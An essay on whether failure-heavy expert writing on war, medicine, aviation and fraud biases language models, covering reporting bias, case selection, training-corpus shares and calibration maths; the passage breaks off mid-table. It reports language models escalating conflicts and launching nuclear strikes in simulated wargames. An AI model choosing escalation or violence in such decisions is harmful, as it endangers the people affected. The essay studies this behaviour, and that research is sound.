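# Whether expert writing about failures skews the language models trained on it

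## The hypothesis and what it would take to show it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, so its predictions about the world come largely from what people have written. Experts on war, medicine, accidents and fraud write mostly about cases that went wrong. "Failure literature" here means their writing about those cases. Some researchers suspect that models trained on it predict bad outcomes too often, or choose them too often when asked to make a decision.

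An early, clear statement of this suspicion appears in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a paper about wargames. The researchers had language models run invented nations and found that the models drifted towards escalation, a move to a more hostile or violent level of conflict. Human players in comparable games tend to be more careful. As a possible reason, the researchers noted that most work in international relations seems to analyse how nations escalate, with much less on how they de-escalate. The models had likely trained on that work, and "this focus may have introduced a bias towards escalatory actions". The researchers called for future experiments to test the idea.

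Rivera and colleagues hedged every step of that passage ("seems", "likely", "may"). They were right to, because they offered no count of the literature and had little or no information about the training data of models such as GPT-4. Others have since repeated the explanation without testing it. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the co-authors, discussed it with Politico, and The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the team's view that peaceful resolutions like that of the Cuban Missile Crisis rarely get detailed coverage, so models have few "non-events" to learn from. The Cuban Missile Crisis is an odd example, because it is one of the crises historians have written about most. Schneider also conceded, "We don't really know why that is." Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer the same explanation for nuclear strategy and call it plausible.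 In September 2026, League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, still treated the origin of the behaviour as unknown. Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis directly for war, medicine, accidents or fraud.

### How a model comes by its expectations

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they feed it an enormous body of text and adjust it until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, lists web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data among the sources. The sources therefore include scholarship, but the list doesn't show how much of that scholarship concerns war.

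Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage with selected data. *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining. A journal article that makes up a tiny share of the pretraining data could have more influence in midtraining if the developers select it.

These stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into the kind of assistant most people know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two of the main techniques: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on specific datasets, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Most people only use a model after post-training, so an odd expectation in its answers could come from any of the stages.

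Because a base model learns by prediction, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. After the words "The ceasefire", it gives some probability to "held" and some to "collapsed". A model's prior is the probability it assigns to an outcome before it gets evidence specific to the case. The base rate is how often that outcome actually occurs among comparable cases. If 40% of ceasefires of a certain kind collapse, and a model told only that such a ceasefire exists gives collapse a 70% probability, its prior is too high. Researchers check calibration by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies over many such questions.

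Someone who learns about flying only from crash reports would learn a lot that is true about ice on wings and worn-out bolts, but would never read about an uneventful flight. If asked how the next flight will end, this reader would have only disasters to go on. And if half the reports mention a tired crew, the reader may conclude that tiredness causes crashes, without knowing how many equally tired crews landed safely.

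Political scientists call this problem selecting on the dependent variable, or selection by outcome, which means choosing cases to study because of how they ended. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Geddes tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and each time the conclusions differed from the original ones. Selection by outcome can therefore mislead a reader about causes as well as frequencies, and a model might learn either mistake.

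Reporting bias is broader. It is the gap between how often things happen and how often text mentions them, and it needs no scholar picking cases. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, set out the problem in 2013, using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. Murder turned up far more often than breathing. They also compared mentions of crashes with American accident figures for 2006:

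| | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

Dividing mentions by crashes gives about 7,300 mentions per airplane crash and less than one per car crash. These figures are rough because the web text covers more than one country and one year, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal. The reporting ratio expresses the same idea as a single number, which is how many times more likely a failure is to be written about than a comparable non-failure. Together with the base rate, it determines what share of the written cases are failures.

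Reporting bias can also favour success, because writers pick what is interesting. Most people who enter a race lose it, yet Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race". Whether expert writing favours failure therefore has to be checked by counting, field by field.

### Three claims

The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

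- **Experts over-sample failures.** To show this, someone has to set the cases in a literature against a list of all comparable cases, including the dull ones: crises that fizzled out, patients who recovered, audits that found nothing. A shelf full of books about wars does not settle it, since the books may also discuss the wars that never came.
- **Models lean towards failure.** Here the evidence is a model's output beside some outside standard, such as a known base rate, the way events turned out, or the choices of people in the same position. Grim answers alone prove little. Some situations are grim.
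- **The over-sampling causes the lean.** This needs an intervention on the training data, or at least a method that traces a model's answer back to particular documents.

The causal claim does not follow from the other two, and work on simpler kinds of knowledge gives it mixed support. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that text over-represents unlikely events and that models may therefore predict them as often as likely ones. But skewed text does not always skew a large model. Writers tend to mention an object's colour when it is unusual, yet when Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, they concluded that very large models can overcome some reporting biases of this sort. That result may not extend to events such as coups and border incidents, because a model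 has many more chances to learn that bananas are yellow than to learn how border incidents usually end.

The cleanest evidence would come from comparing a model trained on the original training set with one trained on a counterfactual training mix, a version of that set changed in one respect. To test the Rivera conjecture, a team would pretrain two models on the same text, except that in one mix it would replace part of the escalation literature with equally expert accounts of crises that ended quietly. Both models would then go through the same post-training and answer the same questions. Similar answers would cast serious doubt on the conjecture, at least for models of that size and for that amount of replaced text.

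Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with a different body of writing in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave badly or well, and the models' own behaviour shifted in the matching direction. But models may be especially likely to imitate text about things like themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that histories of the First World War, for example, would have a similar effect.

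### Four ways of leaning towards failure

"Leaning towards failure" could mean at least four things, and a model can do any one of them without the others. Suppose the model is given a border incident between two states. Asked how likely war is, it might give too high a probability. Asked for a hundred continuations of the story, it might write too many that include a war. Asked for advice, it might recommend a more drastic step than the situation calls for. Told that the neighbour's troops have moved, it might mistake an exercise for preparation for an attack.

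Stated probabilities are the easiest to examine. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models about everyday situations such as exams and shop openings, once for the probability of success and once for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. If a model gives a student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, the total is eight points short, which counts as optimism and scores −8. Fourteen of the models were optimistic on average, by roughly 4 to 17 points, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic. This counts against any general claim that models expect the worst. But the score measures consistency and uses no base rate, so a model could put war at 60% and peace at 40%, score zero, and still overstate the risk of war many times over.

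A question meant to measure a model's prior has to leave out the base rate. When Cho and Koshiyama included the rate in their question, every model repeated it.

How often an outcome appears in a model's generated text can differ greatly from the probability the model gives for it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) instructed GPT-4o to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls it gave the first answer every time, although it described the 70/30 split correctly when asked. A model that behaved the same way might include war in none of a hundred continuations if it put the probability of war at 30%, and in all of them if it put it at 70%. Counting disasters in generated text is therefore a poor way to estimate the probability a model would give.

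Language models have launched nuclear strikes in wargames, but their fiction tends to be positive. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) compared about a thousand science-fiction stories by four models with human ones and scored the relationships between characters from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The models averaged between 0.24 and 0.66, while the human writers averaged −0.06. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, so some of the gap may reflect the tastes of the period. A survey of the field, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), also reports that generated stories cluster around a uniformly positive tone.

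Recommended actions are harder to score because it is often unclear which action is pessimistic. A government that thinks war is likely might strike first or send an envoy. In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama found that the models rated opportunities as more significant than risks, yet six of the seven leaned against taking the proposed action. A model can also have a correct belief and still choose badly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model move through a simple grid of cells and walls. In three illustrative cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. Three cases in a grid are weak evidence about governments, but they show why a test of beliefs cannot replace a test of actions.

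The closest data on how models read ambiguous evidence concern social life. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, gave eight models 604 short episodes in which someone behaves ambiguously and asked for plausible explanations. About 30% of the explanations were negative and 18% positive, with most of the rest neutral. But where an explanation reflected on the person telling the story, 18% were positive and 10% negative. The explanations were more negative about the situation than about the person the models were talking to, which looks more like tact than a general expectation of trouble. The episodes also have no right answer, so it is unclear whether 30% is too high.

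One model, Llama 3.3-70B, appears in both the social study and OptimismBench. It was among the most optimistic on probabilities (+13), but it was the most reluctant of the seven pilot models to recommend action (−70) and gave the largest share of negative explanations (40%) of the eight models that Fong and colleagues tested. Whether Llama "leans towards failure" therefore depends on which of these is measured.

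### Other suspects

Even if a skew is measured well, something other than expert writing could have caused it. News and fiction also dwell on disaster, and models are trained on plenty of both. Post-training can move a model in either direction. Cho and Koshiyama found that it made Llama models more optimistic and mostly made Qwen models less so. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne suspects that training on human feedback produced the restraint one model showed in simulated nuclear crises, but adds that nobody outside the company can prove it. The test itself may also create the behaviour. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models' answers can change with the wording and order of the options.

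League and Dawson give the most attention to how the test should be designed. In their own three-scenario wargame, the AI players kept finding ways out of the conflict until one side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms, and then they used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, varying whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether they set their own goals or are given them. This inexpensive experiment would show how much of the escalation comes from the game's design. It could not show whether the strategy literature contributes, because the model would have the same training in every run.

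## What experts write about and what they leave out

Whether experts write too much about war depends on what the wars are compared with. Most pairs of countries have no quarrel. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, points out that nobody expects Indonesia to invade Bolivia, so the share of all country pairs that fight in a given year is close to zero and almost useless to a forecaster. A useful comparison includes only countries with some real chance of fighting. Political scientists have built two large collections of such cases, and the share that ended in war differs considerably between them.

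### How often confrontations become wars

The broader collection covers militarised confrontations, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) lists 1,881 of them between 1816 and 2014. Only 102, about 5%, reached a battle in a war, and 1,303 killed no soldiers. A similar number killed at least 1,000 soldiers: 79 by the low estimates of deaths and 99 by the high ones. *Project compiles 200 years of conflict data* (Jones, 2023) gives the number of such wars as 80 to 90.

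The narrower collection comes from the International Crisis Behavior project. A case enters it when a country's leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and think that fighting has become more likely. The ICB Project's *Version 16* contains 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021. In the crises since 1945, according to Rao, 17% ended in full-scale war and roughly a quarter involved no violence. The rates also depend heavily on how a crisis began and what the leaders thought was at stake:

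| Cases | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Militarised confrontations, 1816–2014 (Gibler and Miller) | War | 5% |
| International crises since 1945 (Rao) | Full-scale war | 17% |
| Crises that began with a violent act | Serious clashes or full-scale war | 61% |
| Crises that began with a non-violent military move | Serious clashes or full-scale war | 19% |
| Crises that began with a verbal, political or economic act | Serious clashes or full-scale war | 23% |
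| Crises in which leaders saw a threat to their country's existence | Serious clashes or full-scale war | 69% |
| Crises with lower stakes | Serious clashes or full-scale war | 37% |

Much of the gap between 5% and 17% comes from the crisis project's entry rule, which leaves out provocations that fizzled. In *Near crises in world politics*, Iakhnis and James (2019) tried to recover some of the missing cases by looking for disputes in which leaders saw a threat and a deadline but did not yet expect fighting. Their team searched news archives month by month, checked the candidates against academic work, and found 86 near crises that never became crises, such as the downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and a quarrel over propeller technology that Toshiba had sold to the Soviet Union. The crisis project recorded 476 full crises for the same years.

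Near crises are surprisingly few, given that they have to meet fewer conditions than crises. Iakhnis and James think the number is small because their definition picks out only disputes that could easily have become crises. But disputes that die down also leave thinner records. For one of the 86 near crises, the killing of two Albanian soldiers, the sources gave no clear deadline or ending because the tensions "simply faded over time".

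Records of a dispute can leave out a quiet ending, such as a negotiated settlement. The International Conflict Data Project's *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023) criticises an older collection, the Militarized Interstate Dispute data, whose fourth version relied on news stories about how disputes started. The people collecting the stories did not search for the signing of settlements. Negotiated settlements were eight times less likely to appear in that version than in earlier ones, and compromises five times less likely. The codebook promotes a rival dataset, but the mechanism it describes is believable and would affect anyone who learns about disputes mainly from the news.

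Failure is not always rare, either. Diehl (2016), in *Thinking about Peace*, cites studies in which more than 40% of peace settlements in civil wars broke down. If nearly half the settlements described in expert writing collapsed, that writing would roughly reflect the real failure rate.

### Which cases scholars write about

Jonathan Bright and John Gledhill used a computer to sort more than 7,000 journal articles on peace and conflict. Gledhill reports in E-International Relations' *The Study of Peace and Conflict* that a clear majority dealt with violent conflict rather than with making or keeping peace, and that studies of violence received around 50% more citations on average. When they coded a smaller sample by hand, the split was more even, though conflict was still the more common subject. Gleditsch, Nordkvelle and Strand (2014) found in *Peace research* that, across the first 49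 volumes of the *Journal of Peace Research*, a growing share of titles contained "violence" or a related term, while "peace" appeared about as often as before.

These are counts of topics. Calculating the reporting ratio would also require knowing how many of the individual cases in the literature ended in war. If *b* is the base rate and *r* the reporting ratio, the share of failures among the written cases is *rb* / (*rb* + 1 − *b*). If half the cases in some body of writing were wars, then relative to all militarised confrontations, a war would be about 17 times as likely to be written up as a confrontation that stopped short. Relative to post-1945 crises, it would be about five times as likely. Because the ratio depends so much on the comparison group, a claim that scholars "over-sample" war means little unless it specifies one.

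Rao complains that most published statistical models of conflict include every pair of countries, however uneventful their relations. Such a paper may use thousands of peaceful years, but those years are in a data file, and the prose that language models are trained on is about why wars happen.

Geddes's retests show how selecting cases by outcome leads to mistakes about causes. Scholars had noticed that fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil kept their workers under tight control, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7% across the developing world, where more repression went with slightly slower growth. East Asia grew unusually fast, so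 studying only that region had much the same effect as choosing countries by their growth rates, even if the region was chosen for another reason.

Geddes also retested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's account of revolutions, which drew mainly on France, Russia and China and treated foreign military threats as central. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol thought necessary. In seven cases, a country lost a war and territory, or was invaded, and had no revolution in the next twenty years. Two revolutions happened without any such defeat, and only Bolivia's 1952 revolution fitted Skocpol's account. Geddes did not treat this as a refutation, since the countries were not a random sample, but the seven defeats without a revolution make it hard to remain confident in the original claim.

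Histories of the First World War could mislead a reader in the same way. In July 1914 armies mobilised and war followed, but in Rao's figures only 19% of crises that began with a mobilisation, a show of force or another non-violent military move went on to serious clashes or war.

Geddes still thought such studies ideal for working out how something happened and for suggesting possible causes. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, took a similar view of books that used past crises to argue that deterrence theory fails. They called case studies essential for building theories, but dismissed the way these books tested the theory as "so biased as to be useless". Scholars of deterrence also disagreed about what had happened in some of the cases. Achen and Snidal mention the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast held by Taiwan's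 government. One researcher classed it as a success for deterrence, two others classed it as a failure, and another left it out as not acute enough.

### The special case of nuclear strategy

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so writers on the subject have no cases to over-sample. Panda and Reddie argue that the written record still leans towards escalation. Classic authors such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn explored threats, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames tend to place people in situations where someone is already considering a nuclear strike. Far fewer writers discuss how to stop a nuclear war after limited use, or how a government might live with defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war.

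Panda and Reddie add that states have a reason to overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a deterrent threat works only if the other side believes it. Officials and experts are more candid in private about the limits of those threats, but little of that talk becomes training data. If this is right, the public record would mislead a model even if scholars wrote about every crisis in exact proportion. This point is the most convincing part of the argument because it rests on a clear incentive and does not depend on the tastes of academics.

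Still, Panda and Reddie offer their explanation as practitioners, without any counts, and they admit that reasoning about how a model weighs such material is "fraught with uncertainty". Public training text also includes writing by disarmament campaigners and arms-control specialists, as well as official histories of crises, some of which quote once-secret discussions. How much of each a model is trained on would have to be measured.

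A more basic objection is that people often study disasters to prevent them. Gleditsch and colleagues say that peace research focused mainly on reducing war from the beginning. Gledhill compares the field to medicine, where studying a disease helps doctors find a remedy. *Studying peace and studying conflict*, the introduction to a collection of essays, notes that some scholars see the two kinds of research as complementary or even functionally identical. Robert Jervis, whom Panda and Reddie place in the nuclear canon, wrote a well-known book about how leaders misread each other. Someone counting topics might file it under escalation, but a reader could easily come away more cautious.

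The objection has force, but Bright and Gledhill's citation data weaken it a little. Fewer than a fifth of the citations in their sample linked an article on conflict with one on peace, and the articles on conflict were especially insular. The problem and the remedy are often in different papers, though an article on war can draw its own lessons without citing anyone.

The topic of a text and its lesson could also affect a model in different ways. Many careful studies of how crises escalated might lead a model to overestimate how often crises escalate, but also to recommend more restraint. Gledhill worries about a similar effect on human readers. Non-violent revolt is common, yet people now associate words such as "rebel" and "insurgent" with violence, and Gledhill suspects that scholars' preference for violent cases contributes to this. Gledhill did not test any readers, so this is also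 a conjecture.

### Medicine, aviation and fraud

Doctors write case reports, short articles about one patient or a handful, when something about the patient was unusual, such as a rare disease, a bad reaction to a common drug, or an unexpected recovery. Case reports therefore over-represent unusual cases more than bad outcomes. Medical researchers also publish data from large trials and patient registries, including how many people received a treatment and how many got better. A model trained on both kinds of writing has those counts in its training data, although a vivid case may still influence it more than a table does.

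Official aviation reports are almost all about failures, by design. International rules require states to investigate serious accidents, and nobody writes an official report on a routine flight. The reports therefore leave out nearly all of the flying that Gordon and Van Durme's crash figures are based on.

Some safety researchers have objected to this way of learning. Erik Hollnagel calls the usual approach Safety-I, which defines safety as the absence of accidents and studies the accidents. In his alternative, Safety-II, researchers study how people keep things going right on ordinary days by adjusting to varying conditions. Airlines do something related in Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on routine flights and write down what the crew does. These audits cover the uneventful flights that accident reports leave out. But the observers mainly record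 threats and errors and how the crew handled them, so even a flight that went well is recorded as a series of problems. Airlines also keep much of this material private, which limits what a model could learn from it.

Fraud is harder to count than plane crashes because successful fraud stays hidden. Enforcement cases leave out honest firms, so fraud looks more common in the written record than it is. They also leave out firms that cheated without being caught, so dividing the number of enforcement cases by the number of audited firms gives too low a rate. If a model gives a firm a higher chance of fraud than the enforcement figures imply, it could be overestimating fraud or be closer to the truth.

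### How much of the training text is expert writing

Even a badly skewed literature might have little effect on a model if it makes up a tiny part of its training data. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports the shares for an early open dataset of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. Papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, made up 14.4% of the training mix, PubMed abstracts 3.1%, and papers from the preprint server arXiv 9.0%. With two small collections, one of philosophy papers and one of grant abstracts, research writing came to about 27%.

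Hardly any of that is about war. The arXiv papers are mostly mathematics, computer science and physics, and The Pile had no separate source for international relations, accident investigation or auditing. Some writing on these subjects may have come in through the web pages (18.1%) or a large collection of books (12.1%), but the published figures don't show how much. Court opinions made up 6.1%, but they are a skewed sample of disputes because people who settle their differences quietly seldom produce one. Gao and colleagues also included emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as examples of how people write emails. These made up 0.14% of the mix.

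These shares also reflect choices by the people who built the dataset. PubMed Central was about 11% of the raw text, but Gao and colleagues repeated it twice for each pass over the web pages, which raised its share to 14.4%. Because of this repetition, called upsampling, the number of documents in a collection can understate how often a model trains on them.

The Pile is now old. Dolma, a later open corpus of about three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, is mostly web pages, and academic papers make up only a few per cent of it. The institute's newer data for Olmo 3 adds a large collection of scientific PDFs, so the share of expert writing has not simply fallen over time. These figures do not cover the closed models used in most wargame studies, because their developers do not publish the mix of their training data.

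If web pages dominate the training data, journalists may influence a model's predictions more than scholars do, and journalists are also selective about what they cover. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared coverage of causes of death in two American newspapers with mortality statistics. Both papers gave homicides and accidents far more space than their share of deaths, and disease far less. Our World in Data, a research publication, found a similar pattern in 2025 when it compared coverage in three large American news outlets with the causes of death in the United States. An experiment that removed only scholarly writing about failure would leave such news coverage in the training data.

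### How one would count

With an open corpus, researchers can replace much of this guesswork with a count. A keyword search is the easiest way to start, and researchers have already counted mentions of diseases in The Pile in roughly this way. It works badly for conflict, because a search for "escalation" also finds "de-escalation", and an article about a war that never broke out will contain the word "war" many times. Keywords are better suited to gathering a wide pool of possibly relevant documents.

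People would then have to read a random sample from the pool. For each document, two readers would separately record which cases it describes, how each case ended and what lesson the writer draws. The rules for labelling need care, because experts who had studied the Quemoy crisis closely disagreed about whether it was a failure at all. Researchers can use the labelled sample to train a classifier, a program that assigns the same labels to the millions of documents nobody has time to read.

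The classifier will make mistakes, but a second sample, checked by hand, can correct for them. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of the documents as accounts of failure. In the checked sample, it catches 90% of the real failure documents and wrongly flags 20% of the others. The true share is then (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 57%. If the classifier makes more mistakes on scholarly articles than on news, each type of document needs its own correction.

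Counting documents would also understate how much of the text comes from books, because it would treat a military history and a single web page as equals. The average book in The Pile's main book collection is 538 KiB long and the average web page just over 4 KiB, so a military history of average length contains as much text as about 124 web pages. Counting words, and multiplying by the number of times the model trains on each source, would better reflect what the model learns from.

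Bright and Gledhill's study is a useful model for such a project, particularly because their automatic and manual counts differed. But it covers academic journals rather than a training corpus, and its categories don't match the Rivera conjecture. An article on how two governments backed away from a war could count as a study of conflict, and one on a failed peace process could count as a study of peace.

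## How frequencies in text become a model's expectations

Suppose such a count showed that 70% of the ceasefires described in a training corpus collapsed, while only 40% of real ones did. A model would score better in pretraining by predicting 70%, because pretraining compares its predictions only with the text.

### Why training favours the text

At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot and a confident right guess almost nothing. Take a simplified case in which the next word is always "held" or "collapsed", and "collapsed" comes next in a share *p* of the texts. A model that gives "collapsed" the probability *q* pays an average penalty of

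−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

The penalty is smallest when *q* = *p*, the only point where its slope, −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero. When *p* is 70%, the average penalty (using natural logarithms) is 0.61 for a model that predicts 70% and 0.79 for a model that predicts the true rate of 40%, so training would push the second model away from the true rate.

The same reasoning holds for a full vocabulary and for every context. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows that context in the training data. Real models only approximate these frequencies. Most passages longer than a few words occur just once, so a model has to generalise from similar contexts, and its predictions depend heavily on which contexts it treats as similar.

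Some of the most direct evidence that models store text frequencies concerns single tokens. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) showed that one direction in a model's output layer encodes how common each token is. They found this direction in four model families, and it appeared early in training in the one family whose training they could follow. A model's probability for a token is roughly the token's frequency raised to a power λ, multiplied by how well the token fits the context. Frequency counts fully when λ is 1 and not at all when λ is 0.

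λ, which measures how much a model relies on token frequency, was higher after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the". Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ fell as the preceding text grew longer, but it stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens. The models therefore relied on frequency mostly when the context gave little information about the next token. Larger models generally relied on it less, and in long passages Llama-3.1-70B even reduced the probability of common tokens.

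The most common tokens are commas, full stops and articles, so these results don't show that an uncertain model predicts a war. They do suggest looking for a similar effect in questions that give few details about the case.

### From the world to the text

The earlier formula for the share of failures among written cases is simpler in odds, the number of failures for each non-failure. With a reporting ratio of *r*,

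odds of failure in the text = odds of failure in the world × *r*

Imagine 1,000 cases with a base rate of 2%, so that 20 fail and 980 do not. Writers cover all 20 failures but only one in twenty of the others, which makes 49. The reporting ratio is 20, and 20 of the 69 written cases are failures, or 29%. A model that learned this share and nothing else would put the risk at more than fourteen times its real level. The numbers are invented, but the table shows how the result changes with other values:

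| Base rate | Share of failures in the text, ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 29% | 67% |
| 17% | 51% | 80% | 95% |
| 40% | 77% | 93% | 99% |

Evidence about the particular case does not remove the distortion. Suppose a warning sign is five times as common before failures as before non-failures. In the example with a 2% base rate, the real chance of failure after the warning is about 9%. A model that starts from 29% and updates correctly on the warning arrives at 67%, so its estimated odds of failure are still twenty times too high.

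That calculation assumes that writers choose cases only by how they ended. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning in case-control studies. They deliberately include many sick people and fewer healthy ones, and can still estimate how strongly a factor such as smoking is associated with a disease. But if writers prefer failures that came with dramatic warnings, the text will also exaggerate how strongly warnings are associated with failure. If they leave out non-failures, readers have nothing to compare the failures with, which was a problem in some of the studies that Geddes retested.

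### Which texts count

The formula uses the share of failures among the texts that resemble the prompt, not the total volume of writing about failure. A corpus with 300 failures and 700 quiet endings gives the same share as one with 3,000 and 7,000. Thousands of books about the First World War may have little effect on a model's expectations about a fishing dispute if the model treats the two as different kinds of event. In medicine, too, the probability a model gives a disease can differ from what the disease's count in the corpus would suggest.

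Gordon and Van Durme proposed in 2013 that reporting bias varies by genre, with sports pages, for example, over-reporting matches. A model that can infer genre from a prompt can learn a different frequency for each genre. Suppose that 99% of the flights in accident reports crash, but only 1% of those in travel writing do. If a prompt has a 10% chance of being from an accident report and a 90% chance of being from travel writing, the model's best prediction of a crash is 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 11%. If those chances are reversed, the prediction is about 89%, even when the prompt describes the same flight.

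Genre conditioning, as this is called here, can therefore weaken the influence of failure literature on a model's answers or greatly strengthen it. Someone who asks in plain words whether a flight is safe may get an answer drawn mostly from ordinary writing. A prompt that begins with a flight number, the weather and the crew's hours of rest reads like the opening of an accident report. Very few texts that open this way end with a normal landing, so a crash is the correct prediction about how the text continues.

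The corpus may also contain the base rate itself. A model trained on many statements that about 2% of some group of cases fail can repeat that figure when asked, but it may not use it when predicting how one case will end. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested something close to this with ten large datasets about the American population, on subjects such as health, crime and work. One question was "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" They took each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", or asked closed models the same question many times, and compared the results with the survey data. The models did poorly overall.

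Because the survey results are public, this finding counts against the idea that published statistics automatically correct a model's expectations. But the question was about a person, not a percentage. As in Jang and colleagues' test, some of the models may have learned the rate without reflecting it in their answers. The overall result also doesn't show whether the models' errors tended towards bad outcomes.

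A model can also combine facts that no single text puts together. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that writers reveal what is normal when they are surprised. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that people who crash into trees are often hurt. An accident report can also contain evidence of safety. If it says the captain had 9,000 hours of experience, nearly all of those hours passed without a crash. A system that misses such clues can reach badly wrong conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme quote Douglas Lenat on Cyc, an early project to give computers common sense, which at one point concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in its data were.

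### The early experiments

Researchers have studied reporting bias mostly through everyday facts, because the right answers are easy to establish. The experiments from 2013 to 2022 used models that are tiny or long out of date, but they tested the basic argument more directly than most later work has.

Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in text and found that murder was mentioned more often than breathing, and that "was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". People may write about punctuality less because it is unremarkable. The researchers did not test any neural language model.

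Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the exercise with three early language models. They used American statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, such as eating, breathing or being arrested. They then had the models complete phrases such as "The person is …" and compared the models' scores for each action with these estimates. On a measure of the gap where zero is a perfect match, the phrase counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. The models did better than the counts on some common actions, including eating and blinking, but they exaggerated rare ones such as dying, and BERT ranked "killed" as the most likely word after "The person is".

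The models' stories also mixed the dull and the sensational. Given a prompt in which a man turned on a tap, one version of GPT-2 continued with water gushing out of the sink under one setting and with the man's blood sprayed everywhere under another.

Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models amplified the bias in their training text. Prediction error alone would not explain this, because a model that matched its training frequencies exactly would not exaggerate them. But the phrase counts came from a separate Google collection of web text, so some of the apparent amplification may come from differences between that collection and the training text. Shwartz and Choi noted that BERT, trained on Wikipedia with its many biographies of dead people, overestimated dying. RoBERTa, trained on web text, overestimated being murdered or arrested. "The person is" may also be a poor prompt for ordinary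 life, because writers often call someone "the person" in police reports and news stories.

One experiment tested Gordon and Van Durme's idea about surprise by adding sentences such as "yet, somehow, she did not lose her appetite" to a test of cause and effect. This usually made the models' answers worse. Related words influenced the answers, but "not" had little effect. Models of that period could make little use of the clues that might have corrected them.

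Colour allowed a cleaner test because people can say what colour things are. For *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers rated how often each of 521 objects appears in each of eleven colours. Text was a poor guide to the colours of objects. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. Writers also mentioned colour much less often for objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots, than for objects that come in any colour, such as cars. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the text than with the crowd workers' ratings.

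Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shape, material and size. They found that larger models did no better and concluded that the data was the key factor. In their counts from Wikipedia, blue was the most likely colour of a penguin, because a species called the blue penguin has its own article.

Later that year, the colour study by Liu and colleagues contradicted the finding about size by testing much larger models. Phrase counts alone picked the right typical colour for 36% of the objects. The three versions of PaLM, a Google model, did as follows when the prompt included five worked examples:

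| Model size | Correct colour | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|
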